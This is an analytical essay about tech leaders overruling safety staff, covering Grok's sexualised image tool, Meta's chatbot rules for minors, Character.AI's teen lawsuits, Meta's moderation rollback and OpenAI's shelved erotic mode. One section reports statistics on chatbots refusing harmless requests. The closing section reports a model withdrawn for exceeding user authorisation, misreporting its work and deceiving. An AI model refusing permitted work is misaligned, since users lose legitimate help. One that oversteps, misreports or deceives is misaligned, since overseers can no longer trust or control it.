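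The teen version's alerts to parents did not work in tests by Common Sense Media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes, and on another account a tester wrote of needing "a plan to end it". Neither conversation produced an alert, nor did hour-long ones, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. OpenAI intends the alerts for a narrow set of high-risk situations, but a child planning suicide must surely be one of them. Fowler, who was part of the group that ran the tests, also reports that some other protections worked.

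When software detects that a user may be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sends the conversation to human reviewers. In August 2025 it described them as a "small team" that could ban accounts, and said it might refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Late in 2026, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described "a tiny group" that had millions of messages to search and could not keep up.

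A small team does not by itself prove neglect. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to OpenAI data cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Spending five minutes on each person would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers for that subject alone, so OpenAI has to use software to select which chats reviewers read. A delay in reading chats already flagged as dangerous is harder to excuse, because hiring more reviewers would shorten the delay.

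OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The number of referrals does not show how many threats the reviewers reached too late. OpenAI could answer that criticism by publishing how soon reviewers read chats after they are flagged.

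## Who loosened the rules on sexual and romantic chatbots, and why?

OpenAI abandoned its plan for erotic conversations, but three other companies let their companion chatbots take on romantic or sexual roles. Companion chatbots are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Elon Musk's company xAI designed flirtatious characters for its chatbot Grok. Meta offered AI characters on its social networks, and Character.AI built its whole business on them.

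Adults can choose for themselves whether to have sexual conversations with a chatbot, so a company that allows this hasn't necessarily given up a safeguard. The serious disputes concern children, and people whose photos Grok edited without their consent to make them appear undressed.

### How xAI tried to keep people talking to Grok

Grok long trailed ChatGPT in the app-store rankings, which bothered Musk. After he left his government post in May 2025, he became a constant presence at xAI and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. He repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot. The description of the metric comes from two people cited in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, 2026), a Washington Post investigation that draws on internal documents and accounts from more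 than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network.

That spring, xAI had asked the team that helps shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that they would see sexual and disturbing material. People who make a chatbot safer also have to look at such material, so the waiver alone is weak evidence that xAI was loosening its rules. A change in the labelling rules is stronger evidence. Grok learns partly from workers who label its answers, and xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 the company had changed that rule, according to two people. One worker said xAI now allowed them to label AI-generated nudes. Another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

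Within weeks of Musk's return, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. Her system prompt, which The Post obtained, included the line "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and gave her an "extremely jealous personality". The prompt for another companion read, "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question". xAI clearly meant to hold users' attention, since it wrote these instructions in plain English, whereas OpenAI's model had picked up flattery in training, which the company called a mistake. But the warnings that Siddiqui and colleagues describe in detail concern images, not Ani, so the prompts are better evidence of xAI's aims than of it overriding a safety team.

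### The warnings about Grok's image tools

Two people said X's safety teams repeatedly told management that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters were poorly suited to the problem because the company typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, and a photo that Grok had just altered would not match any of them. One xAI worker often saw requests to "undress" someone from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

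X's safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI had dozens in similar roles. That team worked on dangers such as cyberweapons, so its size is better evidence of xAI's priorities than of how the images got through. A small group of senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

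One source told CNN that staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk about Grok's inappropriate content. Another said that he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and that, shortly before the scandal, he complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator.

On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that X's users could use Grok to edit images, including other people's photos, according to Harrison Dupré's timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*. If the anonymous sources are right, xAI and X launched the feature despite a specific warning. Neither company replied to the Post's detailed questions.

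### Three million images in eleven days

Within days, people were asking Grok to put women and girls in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson.

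The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit research group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaled up to the full total, those counts give an estimated 3 million sexualised images and 23,338 of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

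The second figure rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Misjudging ages could add a larger error. The definition was also broad enough to include Musk's own bikini picture. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

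Two other counts support the general scale. The Times used one AI model to identify women and another to identify sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, then checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

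Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement and the Center's estimate could both be true, because he spoke only of nudity and the Center also counted children in swimwear. He added that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes produces something unexpected. But many users got their images by asking for a bikini, without any hacking.

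Grok's average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. The download figure doesn't distinguish people who wanted the image tool from people who had read about the scandal or wanted Grok's newest model, and it doesn't show how many kept using Grok.

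As governments began investigating, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it stopped Grok's public account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The separate Grok app and website kept making sexual images in private.

### Was Musk pursuing growth or opposing censorship?

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that they "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. It did act within about two weeks of the launch, but X's safety staff had reportedly warned of this misuse beforehand.

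Some former employees give a motive other than engagement. One said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately made the model less restricted, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk could have had both motives, and either would have led him to the same decisions. For the companions, the metric and the prompts make it hard to dispute that xAI was pursuing engagement. For the image tools, no published message shows anyone weighing a safeguard against the users it might drive away, so the states have yet to prove that part of their case.

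### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". One rule read, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Horwitz found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

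Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*. The errors may have slipped through a review of 200 pages, but they could still have taught the model to give wrong answers, because staff and contractors used the standards to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots.

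In Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek distinguished between a company letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself. Meta's older safety rules for Instagram mostly governed what one user could do to another. A chatbot's flirtation with a child is Meta's own output, so the company can't blame a stranger who evaded its filters.

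The approvals make this case different from most of those so far, because nobody had to overrule the reviewers if they signed off on the rule themselves. In a letter to Zuckerberg, US senator Markey (2025) noted that in 2023 he had urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots and accused the company of "rushing out a product prematurely".

### What Zuckerberg's colleagues wrote

Evidence of dissent inside Meta became public in January 2026 through filings in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes emails and messages in the filings from early 2024, around the time Meta released its AI companions. Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages or memos, so they show his views only through other people's accounts.

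In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, saying it was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed because "it sexualizes minors". The following month, another employee said that Zuckerberg also wanted to block those characters and to prevent sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers.

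Zuckerberg seems to have sided with his safety staff on those points. New Mexico's allegation that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations is too broad a description of these messages. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, relied on those points when he accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture".

Zuckerberg's reported limit did not clearly protect older teenagers, and it left room for conversations that were romantic or sensual without being explicit. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. He wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship".

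The clearest sign of an override concerns parental controls. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The employee was reporting what managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and the managers could have misunderstood him or used his name to end an argument. Stone's reply, as Reuters reports it, did not address the parental controls.

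A belief in free choice doesn't explain the refusal well, because parental controls would have given parents a choice without restricting what adults discussed with a chatbot. Meta might have had other reasons, such as the cost of building the controls or a wish to avoid delaying the launch, but none appear in the messages that Reuters quotes.

Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach unwise. He worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" His objection concerned Meta's reputation as well as children's safety. He seems to have expected the feature to be popular, but no one in the quoted messages cites a forecast of engagement. The evidence that growth decided the matter is therefore much weaker than for private accounts, where Meta's staff recorded how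 many teenagers the company expected to lose.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors and play sexualized underage characters. Both behaviors conflicted with limits that Zuckerberg had reportedly set a year earlier. Meta may not have trained or tested its chatbots well enough for them to stay within those limits.

Meta announced new parental tools in October 2025, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until an updated version was ready. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative said the suspension reinforced the company's commitment to parental controls. By then, Meta had promised the controls that Zuckerberg had reportedly refused 22 months earlier.

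### Character.AI and its teenage users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google researchers, launched Character.AI in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that they left Google after executives declined to release a chatbot they had built, at least once because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. If so, the founders avoided a safety objection by leaving the company that raised it. Investors valued their start-up at $1 billion within little more than a year.

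People used Character.AI to talk to invented characters, many modelled on celebrities or figures from fiction. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company allowed users aged 13 and over, and that the app was popular with children from the start.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months in intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Garcia alleged that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused his breakdown and death. In September 2025 the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, sued over her suicide, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Other families accused the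 company of giving their children sexual content or encouraging them to harm themselves.

Character.AI agreed to settle five cases early in 2026, including Garcia's (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). The settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Tests by Harrison Dupré and her colleagues are stronger evidence that the safeguards were poor. Shortly after Garcia sued, they found many chatbots devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged them from calling a crisis line.

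On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still create stories and videos, but the ban went much further than a warning or a time limit because it removed the main thing they came to the app to do.

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn declaration that the product had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). He did not say whether those figures came from before or after the ban.

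That engagement produced little money. In its best month, the company took in $5.3 million, or about 44 cents per monthly user. Computing alone cost more than that, averaging about $7 million a month from January to August 2026 ($56.1 million in total), based on figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The app had no ads for most of its life, so longer conversations mainly added to its costs.

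Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company said legal costs had contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence either that unsafe products fail or that protecting teenagers ruined the company. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. The ban came during that period and may have slowed the growth, but it didn't stop it.

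A buyer has bid more than $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### What changed the companies' minds

| | xAI | Meta | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | Musk, according to former staff | Zuckerberg, according to colleagues' messages | The company's leaders; no individual decision is documented here |
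| **Who objected** | Safety staff at X | Child safety staff and Clegg | Parents and regulators; no internal objector has been identified here |
| **Metric at stake** | "User active seconds" | None in the quoted messages | Time spent, though no message links it to a refused safeguard |
| **What preceded the reversal** | Public outcry and government action | Press reports and criticism in Congress | Lawsuits and pressure from regulators |
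| **Time to the reversal** | Three weeks from launch, and only partial | 22 months from the reported refusal | A year from Garcia's lawsuit |

Internal objections did not produce any of these reversals. Safety staff at X and Meta foresaw much of what went wrong, but their companies changed course only after outsiders found out. There is less evidence about Character.AI, which may never have built adequate safeguards or had a safety team to overrule.

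The speed of each reversal seems to have depended on how visible the harm was. Grok posted its images in public, where researchers could count them within days. Compan chatbots' conversations with teenagers are private, so the public learned about them through reporters' tests, a leaked document and bereaved parents. xAI's partial retreat fits this explanation. The company first restricted the images that Grok posted on X, but left its app and website able to produce similar ones in private.

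## When is a leader right to overrule a safety team?

Most of the overrides described so far look bad in hindsight, but lawsuits and leaks rarely reveal safety proposals that leaders were right to reject. Safety staff make mistakes, and their work gives them an incomplete view. A team judged on the scams and threats it misses has a strong incentive to notice them, but it is less likely to hear from someone whose harmless post was removed or whose medical question a chatbot refused to answer. A senior leader has to weigh those harms too, and will sometimes be right to overrule the team.

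### What wrongful removals cost

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts and comments a day, not counting removals from large spam attacks. It estimated that one or two in ten of these removals might have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes.

Some of these mistakes silence the people a rule is meant to protect. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, testified in July 2026 to an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. He said that after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Jewish users told him Meta had removed their posts speaking out against antisemitism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta also took down a drag artist's video over a slur that the performer had used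 self-referentially, which Meta's rules allow. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, pointed out that such errors can also cost people income.

Adults may also reasonably want to take risks that a safety team would prefer they avoid. Someone who lets strangers message her is mostly risking her own peace of mind. But this can't justify leaving up a threat against somebody else, because the person threatened did not choose the risk.

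### Chatbots that refuse too much

A chatbot makes the equivalent mistake when it refuses a harmless request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a test with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of these questions outright because it reacted to alarming words rather than to what people were asking, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused fewer than a tenth.

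Newer models do much better on ordinary requests. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that both models refused well under 1% of harmless requests. But Anthropic was testing its own products, and an average can hide a high refusal rate on sensitive subjects such as medicine. Even a 0.1% refusal rate would mean a million refusals in a billion harmless requests.

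OpenAI has made the most explicit argument for loosening such limits. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the company's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults", by which he meant giving people as much freedom as possible without causing harm. He wrote that ChatGPT should not explain how to commit suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts one. A month later, when announcing a since-abandoned plan for erotic conversations, he said that restrictions meant to protect people in distress had made ChatGPT less useful to many users who had no mental health problems.

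This argument applies well to someone writing fiction. It is weaker for an adult having a psychotic episode, who may be unable to weigh a risk. It also requires OpenAI to know which users are adults. Altman made his announcement in the same month as the "Code Orange" message, when the same decision served both the principle and OpenAI's growth target.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced the largest recent retreat from moderation at any company that still has a big safety operation. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time "to get back to our roots around free expression". Meta ended outside fact-checking in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and brought more political content back into feeds.

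Meta also changed how it looks for violations. It kept searching automatically for the most serious ones, including terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but would rely more on users to report less severe ones. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence threshold for others to remove content. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but said Meta would take down fewer innocent people's posts (Information Age, *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*).

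Meta has not published what its safety staff advised, so this may not have been an override in the strict sense. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* points out that Zuckerberg had also set the earlier rules.

Some defenders of free expression welcomed the changes. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta admitted its automated systems made mistakes, and noted reports that those systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would loosen its rules evenly, not only on contentious American subjects. Inserra (2025), a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the changes praiseworthy in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*.

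Critics doubted Meta's motive for ending fact-checking and its preparation for the change. Many saw the move as an attempt to appease Donald Trump's incoming administration, according to an AFP report in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* notes that Meta also deleted a policy line saying that hate speech can promote offline violence. The same article faulted the Oversight Board for initially welcoming Meta's renewed emphasis on free speech.

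The Oversight Board was more critical that April. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying publicly whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. But in the 11 cases the Board decided that day, a majority agreed with Meta that two videos misgendering transgender people and two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag should stay up. The Board ordered Meta to remove two anti-migrant posts and, unanimously, three posts that advocated violence during the 2024 British riots.

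### Did Meta make fewer mistakes?

By August 2025 Meta had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment is no better. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, of which 150 are harmless. If it then removes only 250 at the same error rate, it makes about 38 mistakes, which is 75% fewer, but it also leaves up about 638 rule-breaking posts that it would previously have removed.

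Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. The estimate for December 2024 implied a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which included the company's first worldwide figures, put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. So Meta's accuracy has probably improved, but by much less than the 75% figure suggests, and about one removal in 12 is still wrong.

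A company can also make fewer mistakes by using more accurate systems instead of setting a higher threshold. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes newer systems that, in early tests, caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer errors. If those results hold in ordinary use, Meta can reduce wrongful removals in that category without letting more violations through. Such tools were less developed in January 2025, so Zuckerberg may have faced a harder choice then than he would today.

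### Did harmful content increase?

Meta's main measure of harm is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content was 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024. It rose to about 0.09% in early 2025 and to 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter. It then fell to 0.15–0.16% before reaching 0.20–0.21%, about one view in 500, in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly three times the rate at the end of 2024.

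Meta conceded that its effort to reduce mistakes had caused the increase in the second quarter of 2025, and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. It attributed the next quarter's rise largely to changes in how reviewers label samples, and the 2026 rise to world events. The later fall came from adjustments to its automated detection, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The January changes therefore explain part of the increase, but nobody outside Meta can say how much.

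Hate speech is harder to assess. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of hateful items Meta acted on fell from 5.8 million to 1.2 million on Facebook, and from 7.4 million to 2 million on Instagram. When the royal commissioner asked for a plausible explanation of the 79% fall on Facebook, Good replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate."

Fewer wrongful removals can't account for most of the drop. If as many as a fifth of the original 5.8 million removals were mistakes, eliminating every one would have reduced the total by about 1.2 million, but it fell by 4.6 million. Most of the posts Meta stopped removing had therefore broken the old rules, unless people were posting much less hate or Meta's error rate for hate speech was far above its average. Some of those posts may be allowed under the new rules. Meta told the commission that its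 rules permit statements such as "immigrants are criminals" (Maguire, 2026, *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry*).

Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. That is possible even after such a large drop in removals, though the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that it should not be. Facebook and Instagram together acted on about 10 million fewer hateful items in a quarter when users produced hundreds of billions of posts and comments. If the extra items left up drew an average number of views, they would add at most 0.005 percentage points to prevalence, which Meta reports only to the nearest hundredth of a point. So Meta's statement may be true but of little use for detecting the effect of this change. The institute is right that small percentages can mean large numbers.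 It estimates that Australians each see hateful material on Facebook about six times a year.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate studied a narrower group of targets. It used AI models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, half from each party, in the six months before and after the changes. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts and reports that total comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The table uses those totals to calculate rates.

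| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats quadrupled, but the chance that a given comment was a threat rose by about two-thirds. Bullying comments more than doubled, but their share of all comments did not rise. A politician still receives four times as many threats, and part of the growth in comments may come from Meta's decision to recommend more political content.

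The study can't show that weaker enforcement caused the rates to rise. Trump returned to office in the same month, and the study doesn't compare the counts with those from a platform that kept its rules. The AI models were only about 79% accurate when people checked them. Meta said it could not address the report because it had not received a copy before publication. According to Ynet, WIRED found that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance.

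An earlier study by ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, examined 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy* reports Meta's reply that the study itself had found that the rate of antisemitic comments fell. In April 2026 ADL said that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content its researchers reported. That percentage doesn't depend on how much people post. But ADL chose the examples, so some of the 93% may reflect disagreement about what the rules should forbid.

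### Testing the decision

For an override to be justified, the leader should state the real reason, weigh the evidence on harm, base the decision on more than an engagement forecast, protect people who cannot consent, and check the results afterwards. A leader can do all of this while disagreeing completely with the safety team.

Zuckerberg did well at stating a reason. He named a real problem and admitted that his solution would let more harmful content through. People dispute whether he gave his whole reason, since Meta also stood to gain from the new administration's goodwill.

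He did worse at weighing the harm. Meta had estimated its mistakes but has not shown that it estimated how much more abuse people would see, or where. The Oversight Board asked it to find out whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries at war. It would have been reasonable to ask that before making a worldwide change, especially one with no obvious deadline.

No public evidence shows that an engagement forecast decided the matter. That is an important difference from 2020, when Meta refused to make teenagers' accounts private by default, a refusal its own documents attribute to growth. But bringing back political content could be expected to increase activity, and a company can trade safety for political favour as well as for users, so a leader who passes this test may still have put the company's interests first.

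Meta continued to proactively hide bullying and other harmful content from teenagers, but it gave no comparable protection to adults whom other users threaten or abuse. Supporters of the changes would answer that offensive speech about a group is part of political debate, and that nobody needs the group's consent to take part in it. People disagree in good faith about which general statements about immigration should be allowed, but there is little dispute about a threat to kill a named person, which Meta's rules still prohibit. The question for such threats is whether Meta finds enough of them if it waits for users to report them.

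Meta has checked the results more openly than most companies in these cases. It publishes precision and prevalence figures, and it acted when violent content increased. But *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*, in The Australian Jewish News, reports that Meta does not record which group hateful conduct targets, so it could not tell the royal commission from its own data whether antisemitism had risen. Meta could have done a better check by keeping the old detection systems running on a random sample of posts, without letting them remove anything, and having people review what they flagged. That would have shown how many innocent posts the change saved for each threat it left up.

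## Which checks inside companies have held?

A company can usually ignore or abolish the internal checks it sets up. Some checks are only advisory, while others can hold a product back until someone approves it. It is hard to judge how strong either kind is until the company would have to give something up to follow it.

### OpenAI's advisers and the erotic chatbot

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts in fields such as psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company and asking it questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council had no power to delay a product.

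Hours later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. In August he had said he was proud of how rarely OpenAI gave in to ideas that would "really juice growth or revenue", and mentioned a "sex bot avatar" as one it had resisted, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. He now defended erotica as a matter of adults' freedom, but the Journal reported that he also suggested it would increase growth and revenue.

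When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, all eight members opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that people could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it would go ahead despite members' concerns.

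OpenAI planned to keep minors from accessing erotica with software that estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. At one point the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though not all would seek erotica. OpenAI said its system performed within industry standards.

If OpenAI's software takes a 15-year-old for an adult, the mistake is unlikely to be corrected, because the teenager has no reason to complain. OpenAI says adults mistaken for minors can restore full access with a selfie. The company could have required proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica, but that would have reduced adults' privacy and probably the number who signed up.

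Ryan Beiermeister, the plan's best-known opponent inside the company, was vice president of the product policy team, which writes the rules for using OpenAI's products. She told colleagues she opposed the plan and thought safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak. OpenAI dismissed her, apparently in early January, and accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Either way, the team that set limits on the product lost its leader around the time the council was objecting to the plan.

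### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI missed the first launch date for its erotic chatbot, in December 2025, and in early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date. On 26 March it confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report.

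The council's advice did not stop the project by itself, since OpenAI kept the plan for about two months after the council unanimously objected. Technical problems probably slowed it more. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Such problems can explain a delay, but a company that still wanted the product would have kept working on them.

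By March some investors were asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for an adult mode with a "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had alarmed them. OpenAI was also shifting its strategy towards productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT, and that same week it announced the closure of its video app, Sora, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

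The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The timing supports that, but the causes overlap. Some staff doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and the harms they and the advisers described were part of the risk to the company's reputation. The advisers may also have influenced the conditions for bringing the product back, because the promised research will cover emotional attachment, one of their main worries. But if the investors were right that the upside was small, the case shows little about whether advice can stop a product that promises a lot of growth.

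OpenAI's plan for an erotic mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company does not appear to have revived the plan since, but it has not formally cancelled it either. ChatGPT for Teens enrols every user whom OpenAI detects as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026), so any improvement in that detection would also remove an obstacle to an erotic mode.

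### When a launch gate stopped a model

In theory, a launch gate is a stronger check than an advisory council. After the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block its release. The clearest later test of that promise came on 28 September 2026, when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release the following month.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them (Egypt Independent, *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’*, 2026). Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models.

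The check held, and the setback was modest. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, appeared on 17 November, seven weeks later. Outside pressure also favoured caution. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry faced demands for accountability, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

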